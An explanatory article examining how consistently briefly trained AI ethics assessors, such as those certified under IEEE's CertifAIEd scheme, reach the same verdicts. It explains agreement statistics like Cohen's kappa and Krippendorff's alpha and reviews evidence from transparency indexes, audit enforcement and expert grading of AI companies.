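# How reliably can briefly trained assessors judge AI systems against ethical criteria?

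## What do AI ethics assessors do, and how much training do they get?

An AI ethics assessor examines an AI system, or evidence about it, and judges whether the system meets written requirements on matters such as transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. Companies and public bodies commission these assessments to show customers and regulators that an outsider has looked at their product. Several organisations now train assessors in a few days and then give them a credential. People who rely on the result need to know whether two such assessors, working separately on the same product, would reach the same verdict, and whether that verdict would be right.

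Ethical criteria are written requirements that an assessor has to interpret in order to apply. For example, a hotel chain may require staff to answer complaints promptly and respectfully. An inspector checking that rule does the same job as an assessor when deciding whether a curt reply after two days satisfies it.

AI ethics assessors mostly rely on judgement, as a driving examiner does when deciding whether a learner showed enough consideration for cyclists. A formal test leaves much less room for judgement. A mechanic who checks a tyre's tread, for example, reads a number from a gauge, and the law sets the minimum. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, promotes its own assessment scheme partly on the grounds that there is "no generally accepted test or standard approach" for the ethics of AI.

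Reliability is the consistency of judgements across assessors, occasions and cases. Two teachers who mark the same essays separately and give nearly the same grades are reliable markers. Their inter-rater agreement is how closely their grades match, and researchers usually express it with a statistic that corrects for matches expected by chance. Validity is whether a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. If both teachers were rewarding neat handwriting, their grades would agree closely but would be a poor guide to who had argued best.

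### From first meeting to certificate

IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme has four suites of criteria. As IEEE defines them, the transparency suite covers openness about the values and choices behind a system's design, and the accountability suite covers the responsibility that people and organisations keep for what their algorithms do. The algorithmic bias suite covers systematic errors that produce unfair outcomes, and the privacy suite covers respect for the private life and public identity of individuals and groups.

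IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna had become the first city to earn the scheme's mark. Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's utilities group, put an email classifier through the pilot. IEEE says the classifier categorizes customer service requests sent to Wien Energie, the group's energy provider.

An assessment begins with an enquiry, in which the assessor and the client agree on the scope of the work and describe the product's "concept of operations" (what the system does, for whom and in what setting), according to IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, a brochure for clients. The assessor already has discretion at this stage. One assessor might describe an email classifier as software that labels messages. Another might include the clerk who handles the labelled messages and the customer whose request for help with a disconnected supply is put in the wrong folder. The wider description includes more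 stakeholders and therefore more ways for the product to do harm.

Next the assessor asks people what they care about, a step known in the scheme as values elicitation. IEEE teaches it in a course for prospective lead assessors, who learn to choose participants, decide what to ask and sort the answers under the four suites. Each task calls for judgement. For example, a participant might object that customers cannot tell whether a person or a machine has read their email. That objection could go under transparency, but there is also a fair case for accountability, and the choice affects which requirements the client later has to meet.

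In profiling, the assessor and the client agree on which values the product affects and how strongly. The resulting risk profile determines which suites apply, so the client helps decide how demanding the assessment will be. A client who wants few requirements has an interest in a low-risk profile, and the assessor has to decide how hard to push back.

The assessor then draws up the criteria. Each criterion includes what IEEE calls ethical foundational requirements. The lead assessors' course includes practice in selecting and customising these requirements and the evidence that would satisfy them, and in rewording the requirements for the client. Discretion probably affects agreement most at this stage, because two assessors could give the same client different lists before either had looked at any evidence. Comparing their final verdicts would then mix disagreement about the product with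 disagreement about what to require of it.

Even with a common list of criteria, some are far easier to judge than others. In slides published by Digital Austria (2022), Dietmar Schabus of Wiener Stadtwerke divided the criteria from the Vienna assessment into rather technical and rather organisational ones. The examples included hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings that govern how a model learns), mitigating false alarms, human authority and autonomy, and avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". An assessor can look up whether engineers tuned a model, but sensible assessors reading the same file might well disagree about whether an organisation is indifferent.

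The client collects the evidence and writes a document, called the Case for Ethics, arguing that the product meets the criteria. Engineers call this kind of document an assurance case. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper that adapts the idea from safety engineering, defines an AI ethics assurance case as a "comprehensive, defensible, and valid justification" of the ethical considerations for a specific system and its application. Vienna's Case for Ethics followed an IEEE template and was about 150 pages long. Schabus listed the kinds of evidence behind it: system architecture, internal and public reports, strategy papers, screenshots, technical documentation, definitions of roles and processes, meeting slides and minutes, implementation details, organisation charts and data analysis results.

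That list matters for validity as well as reliability. Most of the exhibits describe the organisation or its intentions, and the data analyses probably come closest to measuring what the classifier does with real emails. IEEE's European site presents the product certification as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation. An assessor could correctly judge that a company governs its system well and still know little about how the system behaves when something goes wrong.

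While the client builds its Case for Ethics, the assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence, so the assessor also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. This makes helping hard to separate from judging. According to the client brochure, the client submits the case, but the lead assessors' course trains assessors both to create and to evaluate one.

A certifier, separate from the assessor, independently reviews the Case for Ethics and related material, writes an assessment report and issues the certificate. This protects against a careless or over-friendly assessor, but less so against an odd scope, because the certifier starts from a document whose boundaries, risk profile and criteria the assessor has already helped to set. The certifier may also have had the same training as the assessor. IEEE's *Authorized CertifAIEd™ Assessor*, an earlier flyer, includes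 reviewing assessment documents for certification among the tasks open to authorised assessors.

IEEE has since added a lighter product. Under the "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" licence, a lead assessor carries out what IEEE calls a "basic review" and submits it for a public registry. The published steps include no certifier, so a buyer who sees the logo appears to be relying on a single assessor. IEEE says these reviews do not meet the requirements of full certification. A new lead assessor pays $999 a year for the licence, and the company pays $499 a year for each listing.

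### The route to becoming an assessor

As of late 2026, the training has two stages. IEEE asks candidates for the CertifAIEd Professional Certification to have at least one year of professional work with AI, though its enquiry form also accepts a year of project management. Candidates take a 3.5-day course, online or in person, or study alone, then sit an exam. The certificate lasts three years. Self-study and the exam together cost about $1,200 for IEEE members and $1,450 for others.

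This first certificate makes the holder a "professional" in AI ethics. To lead assessments, the holder then takes the Practical Assessment Master Class, an online course that costs $1,995. Participants work through a mock assessment, from the concept of operations to the Case for Ethics, and play both the lead assessor and the subject-matter expert. Those who complete the class earn the Lead Assessor credential and are, in IEEE's words, "ready to start conducting assessments". In its description of the class, IEEE does not say how many days it takes.

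People whom IEEE authorised under the earlier rules can use their old credential to enter the Master Class. If they complete it by June 2027, they get six months' free use of the assessment logo. IEEE does not present this deadline as the date their credentials lapse.

The earlier route had about the same amount of teaching but a different final assessment. ZHAW's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessor Training* describes a May 2025 course at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences that had no prerequisites. The first day introduced AI ethics, the criteria suites and profiling, with Vienna as the use case. The second day covered transparency and accountability, the third covered privacy, algorithmic bias and some exam preparation, and the exam took up the last morning. Each suite thus got about half a day, including group exercises. A February 2025 version in Dubai, described in *Certified Artificial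 Intelligence Ethics Assurance in Financial Ecosystems* from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), ran for four seven-hour days, with the exam on a separate date.

IEEE's *Certificate of Completion* for the old course carried a warning that the training was "not sufficient for" authorised status as an assessor. Candidates also had to write a case for their own competence. Under the procedure in a 2023 IEEE brochure, each member of a review panel scored this application, the panel interviewed the candidate, and the evaluators then agreed on a final score and recommended approval. Authorisation lasted two years.

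It is hard to say which route should produce better assessors. The panel assessed each candidate individually, with more than one evaluator scoring, and the published outline of the new route includes no equivalent. The new route requires some work experience and has candidates rehearse a whole assessment, which could hardly fit into three days of lectures and group exercises. Neither route, as IEEE describes it, has candidates judge the same product separately and then compare verdicts, which would be the most direct preparation for agreeing with one another.

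The number of assessors has grown quickly. IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries in a November 2024 press release on Business Wire. By the end of July 2026, its public list had about 305 names, nearly half of them lead assessors. Few assessors seem to have taken the newer steps. IEEE's registry of certified professionals lists roughly 240 people, and only 19 of them have an entry in the columns for master skills, lead assessor or licensed assessor.

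Certified products are much harder to find. Besides Vienna, the public record includes the software company Digicust. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, assessed Digicust's AI over about a year and finished in summer 2024, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*. IEEE's product registry may list others. Unless it lists a great many, most authorised assessors cannot have taken a product through to certification, and any skill they have at judging comes from the course and their other work.

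### How the course compares with others

Courses for this kind of credential typically last three or four days. The *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification* from BSI, the British standards body, is longer, at 6.5 days. It is for people who audit a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for AI, against an international standard. This is a narrower task than judging whether a product is ethical, but the auditors still get nearly twice as much instruction as CertifAIEd professionals.

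Software testers have their own AI credential from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB). ORSYS's *ISTQB* lists a four-day, 28-hour course, and the one-hour exam has 40 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 65%. Springest's listing, *Software Testing ISTQB Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)*, specifies a closed-book exam and recommends at least 18 months of software testing experience beforehand. An exam like this can show that a candidate knows the syllabus, but not whether two candidates who passed would weigh the same 150 pages of evidence alike.

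Some courses are shorter and have looser requirements. Tonex's *Certified AI Assessor (CAIA) Certification Program* covers ethics, security and risk analysis in two days. The US government's NICCS training catalogue lists Tonex's more senior-sounding credential, *Certified Lead AI Assessor (CLAI)*, as an online, self-paced course with no prerequisites.

Assessors' titles are a poor guide to their training, and some course sellers use the word "certified" more loosely than others. PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, runs a four-day course for its Certified Artificial Intelligence Professional credential. PECB's *Certified Artificial Intelligence Professional Candidate Handbook* reserves "certified" for credentials that follow ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, and ranks certificates for finishing a programme below these.

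"Briefly trained", then, means about two to seven days of instruction in the assessment itself, often on top of years in another profession. IEEE aimed its 2023 brochure at compliance officers, risk managers, management consultants and data scientists, among others, and its current page adds human resources staff, insurance underwriters and legal departments. One of the instructors in Dubai had more than 30 years in business and technology consulting. A privacy lawyer and a machine-learning engineer can hold the same credential after the same three and a half days, and each will probably read an ambiguous criterion much as their profession taught them to.

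## How is agreement between assessors measured, and how much is enough?

Suppose the privacy lawyer and the machine-learning engineer separately assess the same 100 AI systems against the same criteria, and each gives every system a pass or a fail. The simplest measure of their agreement is percentage agreement, the percentage of systems on which their verdicts match. If they match on 85 of the 100, percentage agreement is 85%.

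How impressive that is depends on how many systems pass. Suppose the lawyer passes 88 of the 100 files. Someone who passed all 100 without opening any would agree with the lawyer on 88, more than the engineer did. Percentage agreement makes assessors look more reliable than they are whenever nearly every system passes. In a certification scheme most systems probably will pass, since clients prepare their evidence with the assessor's help and have little reason to pay for an assessment they expect to fail.

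Agreement is also harder to reach when raters have more categories to choose from, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Agreement of 85% is therefore harder to reach on a five-level scale than on a pass/fail question.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for matches that would turn up even if the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other. The formula is:

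kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance given the two assessors' pass rates. The denominator is the largest possible gain over Pe, so kappa is the share of that gain the assessors achieved. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

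Here are two samples of 100 systems, with the lawyer as assessor A and the engineer as assessor B.

| | Lopsided sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 43 |
| Only A passes | 8 | 8 |
| Only B passes | 7 | 7 |
| Both fail | 5 | 42 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the lopsided sample, A passes 88 systems and B passes 87. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a system 76.6% of the time (0.88 × 0.87) and both would fail it 1.6% of the time (0.12 × 0.13), which gives a Pe of 78.1%. Their actual agreement of 85% is 6.9 percentage points higher, out of a possible 21.9, so kappa is about 0.31. In the balanced sample, A passes 51 and B passes 50. Pe is then 50%, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

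### Poor assessors or a lopsided sample?

Statisticians have argued for decades about what a low kappa means when raw agreement is high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which two examiners checked 60 dogs for an eye abnormality and decided whether to clear each dog for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the matches were clearances. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the matches into 27 clearances and 26 refusals, without changing the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

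Kappa can even fall to zero, as it did in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms, on tasks where one of the two annotators gave the same verdict every time. In *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled students' written reflections. For one rarely used label, they agreed 95.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.000.

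Critics of kappa take such results as evidence that it gives assessors a lower score because of the sample they happened to get. Its defenders reply that when almost everything passes, the fails are the only real test of whether assessors can tell a good system from a bad one. In the lopsided sample, A failed 12 systems and B failed 13, with only five in common. Kowalska and colleagues describe a way to measure agreement separately for each verdict. For fails, it is twice the number of shared fails divided by the total number of fails the two assessors gave. This gives 40% for fails and 91% for passes in the lopsided sample, and 85% for both in the balanced sample.

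Both sides have a point, at least in a simple model. Suppose each of the two assessors gets 92% of verdicts right, for sound and defective systems alike, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If half of the 100 systems are defective, the expected counts are very close to those in the balanced sample. If only five are defective, the expected counts almost exactly match the lopsided one. So the critics are right that kappa can drop from 0.70 to 0.31 with no loss of skill. But about 62% of each assessor's fails in the lopsided sample would be mistakes, compared with 8% in the balanced one. A client who gets a fail in the lopsided sample therefore has good reason to doubt it, and I would not want a scheme to dismiss the low kappa as a mere artefact.

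The same low figure could also come from worse assessors. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem arises when one outcome is very common, or when an evaluator leans towards one verdict whatever the case. Kappa alone does not separate these causes, so a scheme that publishes it should also publish the four counts. The criterion itself may also leave room for disagreement. To check this, Inel (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, suggests repeating the exercise. If raters disagree just as much the second time but their combined results stay the same, the task is probably subjective.

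Some researchers prefer other statistics to kappa. Kowalska and colleagues discuss one that is twice the observed agreement minus one. It gives 0.70 for both samples and so ignores the difference between them. Another, the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, uses a different formula for chance agreement. It gives 0.81 for the lopsided sample and 0.70 for the balanced one, the reverse of kappa's ranking. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance and does not repair kappa. A scheme could therefore make its assessors look better by switching statistics, and readers should be wary of any scheme that reports AC1 alone.

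### Levels, gaps and scores

Many assessments have more than two outcomes. An assessor might rate a privacy requirement as unmet, partly met, largely met or fully met. Plain kappa treats a one-level difference the same as a three-level one. Weighted kappa, which suits two assessors using ordered levels, gives partial credit when their ratings are close. With four levels, linear weights give two-thirds credit for a one-level difference, and quadratic weights give eight-ninths.

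The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. The neurologists chose the same class for only 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg, but most of their disagreements were one class apart. Those counts give a kappa of about 0.21 unweighted, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights.

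Even weighted kappa can be low when raters mostly agree, if most items in the sample receive the same score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-generated legal summaries, two raters gave identical scores on one dimension 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha suits a scheme with many assessors, each of whom sees only some of the products. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ordered levels or numerical scores. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate it with five observers who rated how competitive 40 newspaper articles made a political challenger look. The observers supplied 159 of the 200 possible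 ratings. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation used the order of the four levels, and 0.48 when it did not.

Alpha has the same weakness as kappa when one verdict dominates. For the lopsided sample, alpha is about 0.32. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa.

For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the products. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes several versions, and the difference between "consistency" and "absolute agreement" is especially important for certification. Suppose assessor A gives three products 60, 70 and 80, and assessor B gives them 50, 60 and 70. They rank the products in the same order with the same gaps between scores,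 so the consistency version is a perfect 1.00. The absolute-agreement version is 0.67, because B is ten points harsher. If the pass mark is 65, the middle product passes with A and fails with B, so a scheme with a fixed pass mark should report absolute agreement.

### One assessor or a panel

Averaging several assessors' scores gives a more reliable result than using one assessor's score, because some of their individual errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the improvement:

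reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of a single assessor and k is the number of assessors. If r is 0.35, three assessors together have a reliability of 1.05/1.70, or about 0.62. Seven reach 0.79, so it takes eight to pass 0.80. If r is 0.60, three assessors are enough to pass 0.80.

The formula assumes that the assessors work separately, are about equally reliable and make unrelated errors. If all eight learned the same misreading of a criterion on the same course, averaging their scores would not remove the error. The formula also does not cover CertifAIEd's combination of assessor and certifier, because the certifier reviews a case that the assessor helped to shape instead of scoring the product independently.

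Readers also need to check whether a scheme's published reliability is for a single assessor or for the average of several, since James distinguishes between the ICCs for each. A scheme could truthfully report a reliability of 0.81 for panels of eight, but for a client who gets one assessor, the reliability is 0.35.

### Where the thresholds came from

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch. They called values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example involving two neurologists. Researchers in many fields have since used the labels as a general grading scale.

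Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. Researchers in content analysis, the systematic classification of texts and other media, commonly treat 0.80 as good reliability and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta's 1996 paper *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* brought these figures into language technology, along with Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used. Part of the reasoning was that researchers often cannot detect a relationship between two variables if the reliability of both is below 0.7. That concern is sensible for someone studying thousands of newspaper articles, where many individual errors may cancel out, but it has little bearing on a developer whose product gets one verdict.

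*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable, while James notes that medical and psychological researchers often look for an ICC above 0.75. Depending on the convention, the balanced sample's kappa of 0.70 is "substantial", acceptable, or only good enough for tentative conclusions.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the lopsided sample's kappa runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.58, or from slight to moderate agreement. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% risk that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95% risk that it was below 0.80, so whether those ratings were good enough depended almost entirely on which minimum the researchers had chosen.

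### What disagreement costs

A better way to set a minimum is to work out how each level of reliability would affect developers. A product's true score is the average that a very large number of assessors would give it. Suppose true scores typically differ from the average across products by about ten points (a standard deviation of ten), and individual assessors' errors follow a bell curve. The table shows what would happen to products whose true scores are five points from the pass mark.

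| Reliability of one assessor | A product five points above the mark fails | A product five points below the mark passes with at least one of three assessors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 36% | 73% |
| 0.60 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 7% | 19% |

At a reliability of 0.35, a product that deserves a narrow pass has more than a one-in-three chance of failing. Even at 0.80, the conventional threshold for good reliability, the chance is about one in six. A product that deserves to score 20 points above the pass mark would fail only about 7% of the time at 0.35, and almost never at 0.80.

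The last column matters if developers can choose their assessor. A developer whose product should fail can try assessors in turn and publish only a pass. At a reliability of 0.35, three attempts would produce a pass nearly three times in four. If one assessor is known to be ten points more lenient than the rest, the developer may only need to approach that one. Even a perfect consistency score would not reveal this difference in leniency.

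Percentage agreement can also hide this risk. The two assessors agree 85% of the time in both samples, but B would pass only seven of the 49 systems that A failed in the balanced sample, compared with seven of the 12 in the lopsided one. In the lopsided sample, a developer whom A had turned down would therefore have a better-than-even chance of passing with B. Some of B's passes may correct A's mistakes, but agreement figures cannot show how many.

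A single-assessor reliability of 0.80 therefore looks like a reasonable minimum where one verdict decides the outcome, though it is still rather low for products near the pass threshold. A scheme that cannot reach 0.80 could send borderline products to a second assessor, which would cost far less than a panel of eight for every product. The scheme would have to choose the second assessor itself and record every verdict, including those from assessments the developer abandoned. Otherwise, developers could use the second assessment to shop for a more favourable verdict.

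## How far do assessors agree when they judge AI products and the companies behind them?

No scheme that certifies people to assess AI ethics, including IEEE's CertifAIEd, appears to have published a study comparing several of its assessors' verdicts on the same product. Such a study would be the clearest evidence of how far assessors agree. Schemes may have unpublished results, but a client choosing an assessor cannot see them.

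A basic study would not cost much. With the client's permission, IEEE could give Vienna's 150-page Case for Ethics to 20 assessors and ask each of them separately which criteria the evidence meets. But this would only measure agreement on the last step of an assessment. To test whether assessors would draw up the same criteria, each would have to start from the first meeting with the client, and few clients would agree to repeat the process 20 times.

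### Frameworks without agreement data

The problem extends beyond certification. A review of 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk found that they rely mainly on assessors' subjective evaluations. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) draws on that review and presents a bank of questions intended to give assessors more structure. Lee and colleagues, who work mostly at Australia's national science agency, tried it on eight AI projects. They chose three to five questions for each ethical principle, tailored them to the project, and interviewed one to four team members for up to an hour and a half.

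One assessor took part in each interview, along with one or two observers. In a set-up like this, the observers could rate the answers separately, which would measure agreement with little extra work. It would still miss disagreement that comes from the choice of questions, because two assessors who each tailored the questions might ask different things.

In *EEFA*, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) go further and set a target for agreement, a kappa of 0.70 between two trained raters, but they leave testing it to future work. Their framework is for AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, such as managing someone's email. A rater scores what the agent did on 21 points, including whether it asked before doing something irreversible and whether it kept usable logs. On each point, the agent gets 0 if the expected behaviour is absent, 1 if partial or inconsistent, and 2 if clear and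 consistent.

Even a successful test would provide little evidence of how reliably people can judge agents. The two raters would apply the framework to six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using published documentation and code to judge which ethical matters each benchmark covers. Pallikala and Hariprasad also plan to test three agents, but set no agreement target for that part.

The choice of statistic could be a problem too. Each benchmark gets a score from 0 to 10 on each of five dimensions, so six benchmarks give only 30 pairs of scores. Unweighted kappa would also treat a one-point disagreement the same as a ten-point one.

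To their credit, Pallikala and Hariprasad say they would have to revise the framework if raters could not apply it consistently. But no one has tested that yet, so it seems premature for them to present the framework as a practical way to assess compliance with the EU's AI Act.

### Scoring what a document reports

Researchers have measured agreement on the easier task of scoring how fully a document reports something. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outside researchers, to see how thoroughly each one reported evaluations of seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

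Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the documents, using a written guide.

| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the impact, or only a generic reference |
| 1 | A vague mention of an evaluation, such as "We check for X" |
| 2 | Concrete results or methods, but without enough methodological detail |
| 3 | Enough detail for a reader to understand or reproduce the evaluation |

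The guide differed slightly for environmental and financial costs, where a document could earn a 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of chip and the running time, that let a reader estimate the cost.

Most items had a single annotator, and the team made spot checks. To measure agreement, two annotators separately scored 390 items, 140 from developers' release reports (20 models, each scored on seven impacts) and 250 from the later sources. Krippendorff's alpha, accounting for the order of the four levels, was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources. By Krippendorff's convention, only 0.83 counts as good reliability.

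Across both samples, the two annotators gave the same score to 333 of the 390 items, or 85.4%. They differed by one point on 42 items, by two points on 13 and by the full three points on two. The annotators discussed their disagreements, and a lead author settled them.

The 85.4% figure somewhat overstates how well the assessors agree, because many of the reports had nothing to score. Across all 186 release reports, about two-thirds of the possible entries were blank, and for labour conditions 92% were. Alpha is the better guide because it makes some allowance for these easy matches.

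The written guide also left some room for interpretation. A "generic reference" to bias scores 0, while a "vague mention" of an evaluation scores 1. An annotator could reasonably give either score to "We take bias seriously and examine our models for it." Developers' reports probably contain more sentences like this than outside researchers' papers. On average, developers' own reporting scored 0.77 and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Such sentences may partly explain why alpha was lower for the release reports, though the two samples also differed in other ways.

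Judging whether a system is ethical is harder than checking what its developer reported. Reuel and colleagues say they assessed only whether reporting was present, not whether the evaluations were sound. Suppose a developer publishes the carbon emissions from training a model and explains exactly how it calculated them. Both annotators should give the report a 3, whether the emissions were tiny or enormous. An ethics assessor would have to decide whether the emissions were acceptable, which depends on what the model is for, what the alternatives were and how much pollution is too much.

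Candour raises a similar problem. Under the guide, a developer that admitted it had not tested for bias would score 0, the same as one that said nothing. No such case came up, but the rule would have been easy to apply. Without it, one assessor might credit the developer for honesty and another might not. Assessors using ethical criteria would therefore probably agree less often than these volunteers did.

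### Scoring what a company discloses

A larger exercise gave a similar result. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator earns a company one point for disclosing a specific piece of information, such as how much energy it used to train its main model. Two team members separately scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion.

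This is raw agreement, but the published scores allow a rough estimate of kappa. Companies averaged about 31 points when the team first scored them. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.75, close to the lower of the two alphas in the social-impact study.

Agreement was about 85% in both the 2023 and 2024 editions. One possible reason it rose in 2025 is that the team rewrote most of the indicators and made some of them more specific. For example, an older indicator gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Its replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The team also clarified that for an evaluation to count as reproducible, the developer must release its code and prompts. But average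 scores also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, so scorers may have found it easier to agree because more companies disclosed nothing.

Disagreements on single indicators matter less for a company's total score because they can cancel out. The 138 disagreements come to about 11 per company. If they went in either direction at random, the two scorers' totals for a company would typically differ by about three points. A three-point difference is small compared with the gap between IBM, which scored 95, and xAI, which scored 14, but it could change the order of companies in the middle, where most scores fell between 26 and 46.

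Disagreement between assessors matters more when a certificate requires a product to meet every criterion. Suppose there are 20 criteria, and two assessors have an 89.4% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They would agree on the whole list only about 11% of the time. When they disagreed, both might still refuse the certificate, but they would tell the client to fix different things.

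The two scorers also worked from the same file of evidence for each company. Assessors who had to find their own evidence would have more opportunity to disagree. Six of the companies had not submitted a report, so team members searched for the information and an AI agent ran a separate search. On average, for each company, the agent missed information the team had found on eight indicators and found information the team had missed on 13. The evidence from the two searches therefore differed noticeably on about a fifth of the indicators, though this would not always have changed the score. Two people searching separately would probably miss different things too.

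The companies' replies changed the results even more. After the first round of scoring, Wan and colleagues sent each company its report and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs' score rose by 19 points. Some of the information was new, so the gains do not mean that the scorers had misread the evidence. Still, two scorers could agree perfectly and both be about ten points below the score they would give after the company responded. In a CertifAIEd assessment, where the assessor comments on the client's evidence as it comes in, a more persistent assessor might obtain better evidence and reach a more favourable verdict.

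### Deciding whether an employer complies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. An investigator checking compliance applies a rule to an organisation, which is closer to an ethics assessor's job than scoring a document is.

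Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The students could establish whether an employer had posted a document where an applicant could find it, but not whether the other employers had broken the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in hiring decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might therefore be breaking the law or might have no tool that needs one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Better training would not have solved this problem, because the students lacked the facts they needed.

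Professional investigators have also reached very different results. The New York City department that enforces Local Law 144 reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases (*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, 2025). Counting potential breaches is a looser standard, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, whether a company was flagged seems to have depended heavily on who reviewed it.

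### Grading a company's safety practices

Experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) have much more to interpret. For the July 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine AI companies under 37 indicators and sent it to seven experts. The experts gave each company letter grades in up to six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks (companies' published plans for managing the dangers of their most advanced models). Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

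The institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the experts agreed. A company can average close to zero only if nearly every expert failed it, but an average in the middle of the scale is ambiguous. Google DeepMind's C for its safety framework could mean that every expert gave it a C, or that half gave it an A and half an F.

This is a missed opportunity, because several experts rarely grade the same safety frameworks. Five of the nine companies had published a framework, and their average grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. The institute could publish the individual grades without naming the experts. Readers would then know whether the difference between OpenAI's C+ and Google DeepMind's C was larger than the typical difference between two experts grading the same company.

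The experts' comments suggest that they disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of reported incidents might mean that a company treats its staff well or that its staff are afraid to speak, so experts could agree on the facts and still give different grades.

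The experts may also have applied some considerations unevenly. Several of the companies do military work, but the Future of Life Institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grading consistent.

Small differences in the index therefore deserve little attention. Z.ai ranked above Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87, on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the report lists its grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Changes between editions are also hard to interpret, because the institute added one expert and two indicators in this edition.

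### Judging an ethical principle directly

One small workshop did publish the spread of its experts' answers. In *Measuring adherence to AI ethics*, Pokholkova, Boch and colleagues (2024) asked 13 experts from finance, insurance, universities, consulting and the public sector how well AI credit scoring, which predicts whether borrowers will repay, meets the principle of transparency. Of the 11 who answered, two chose "critically low", six "low", two "satisfactory", one "good" and none "excellent".

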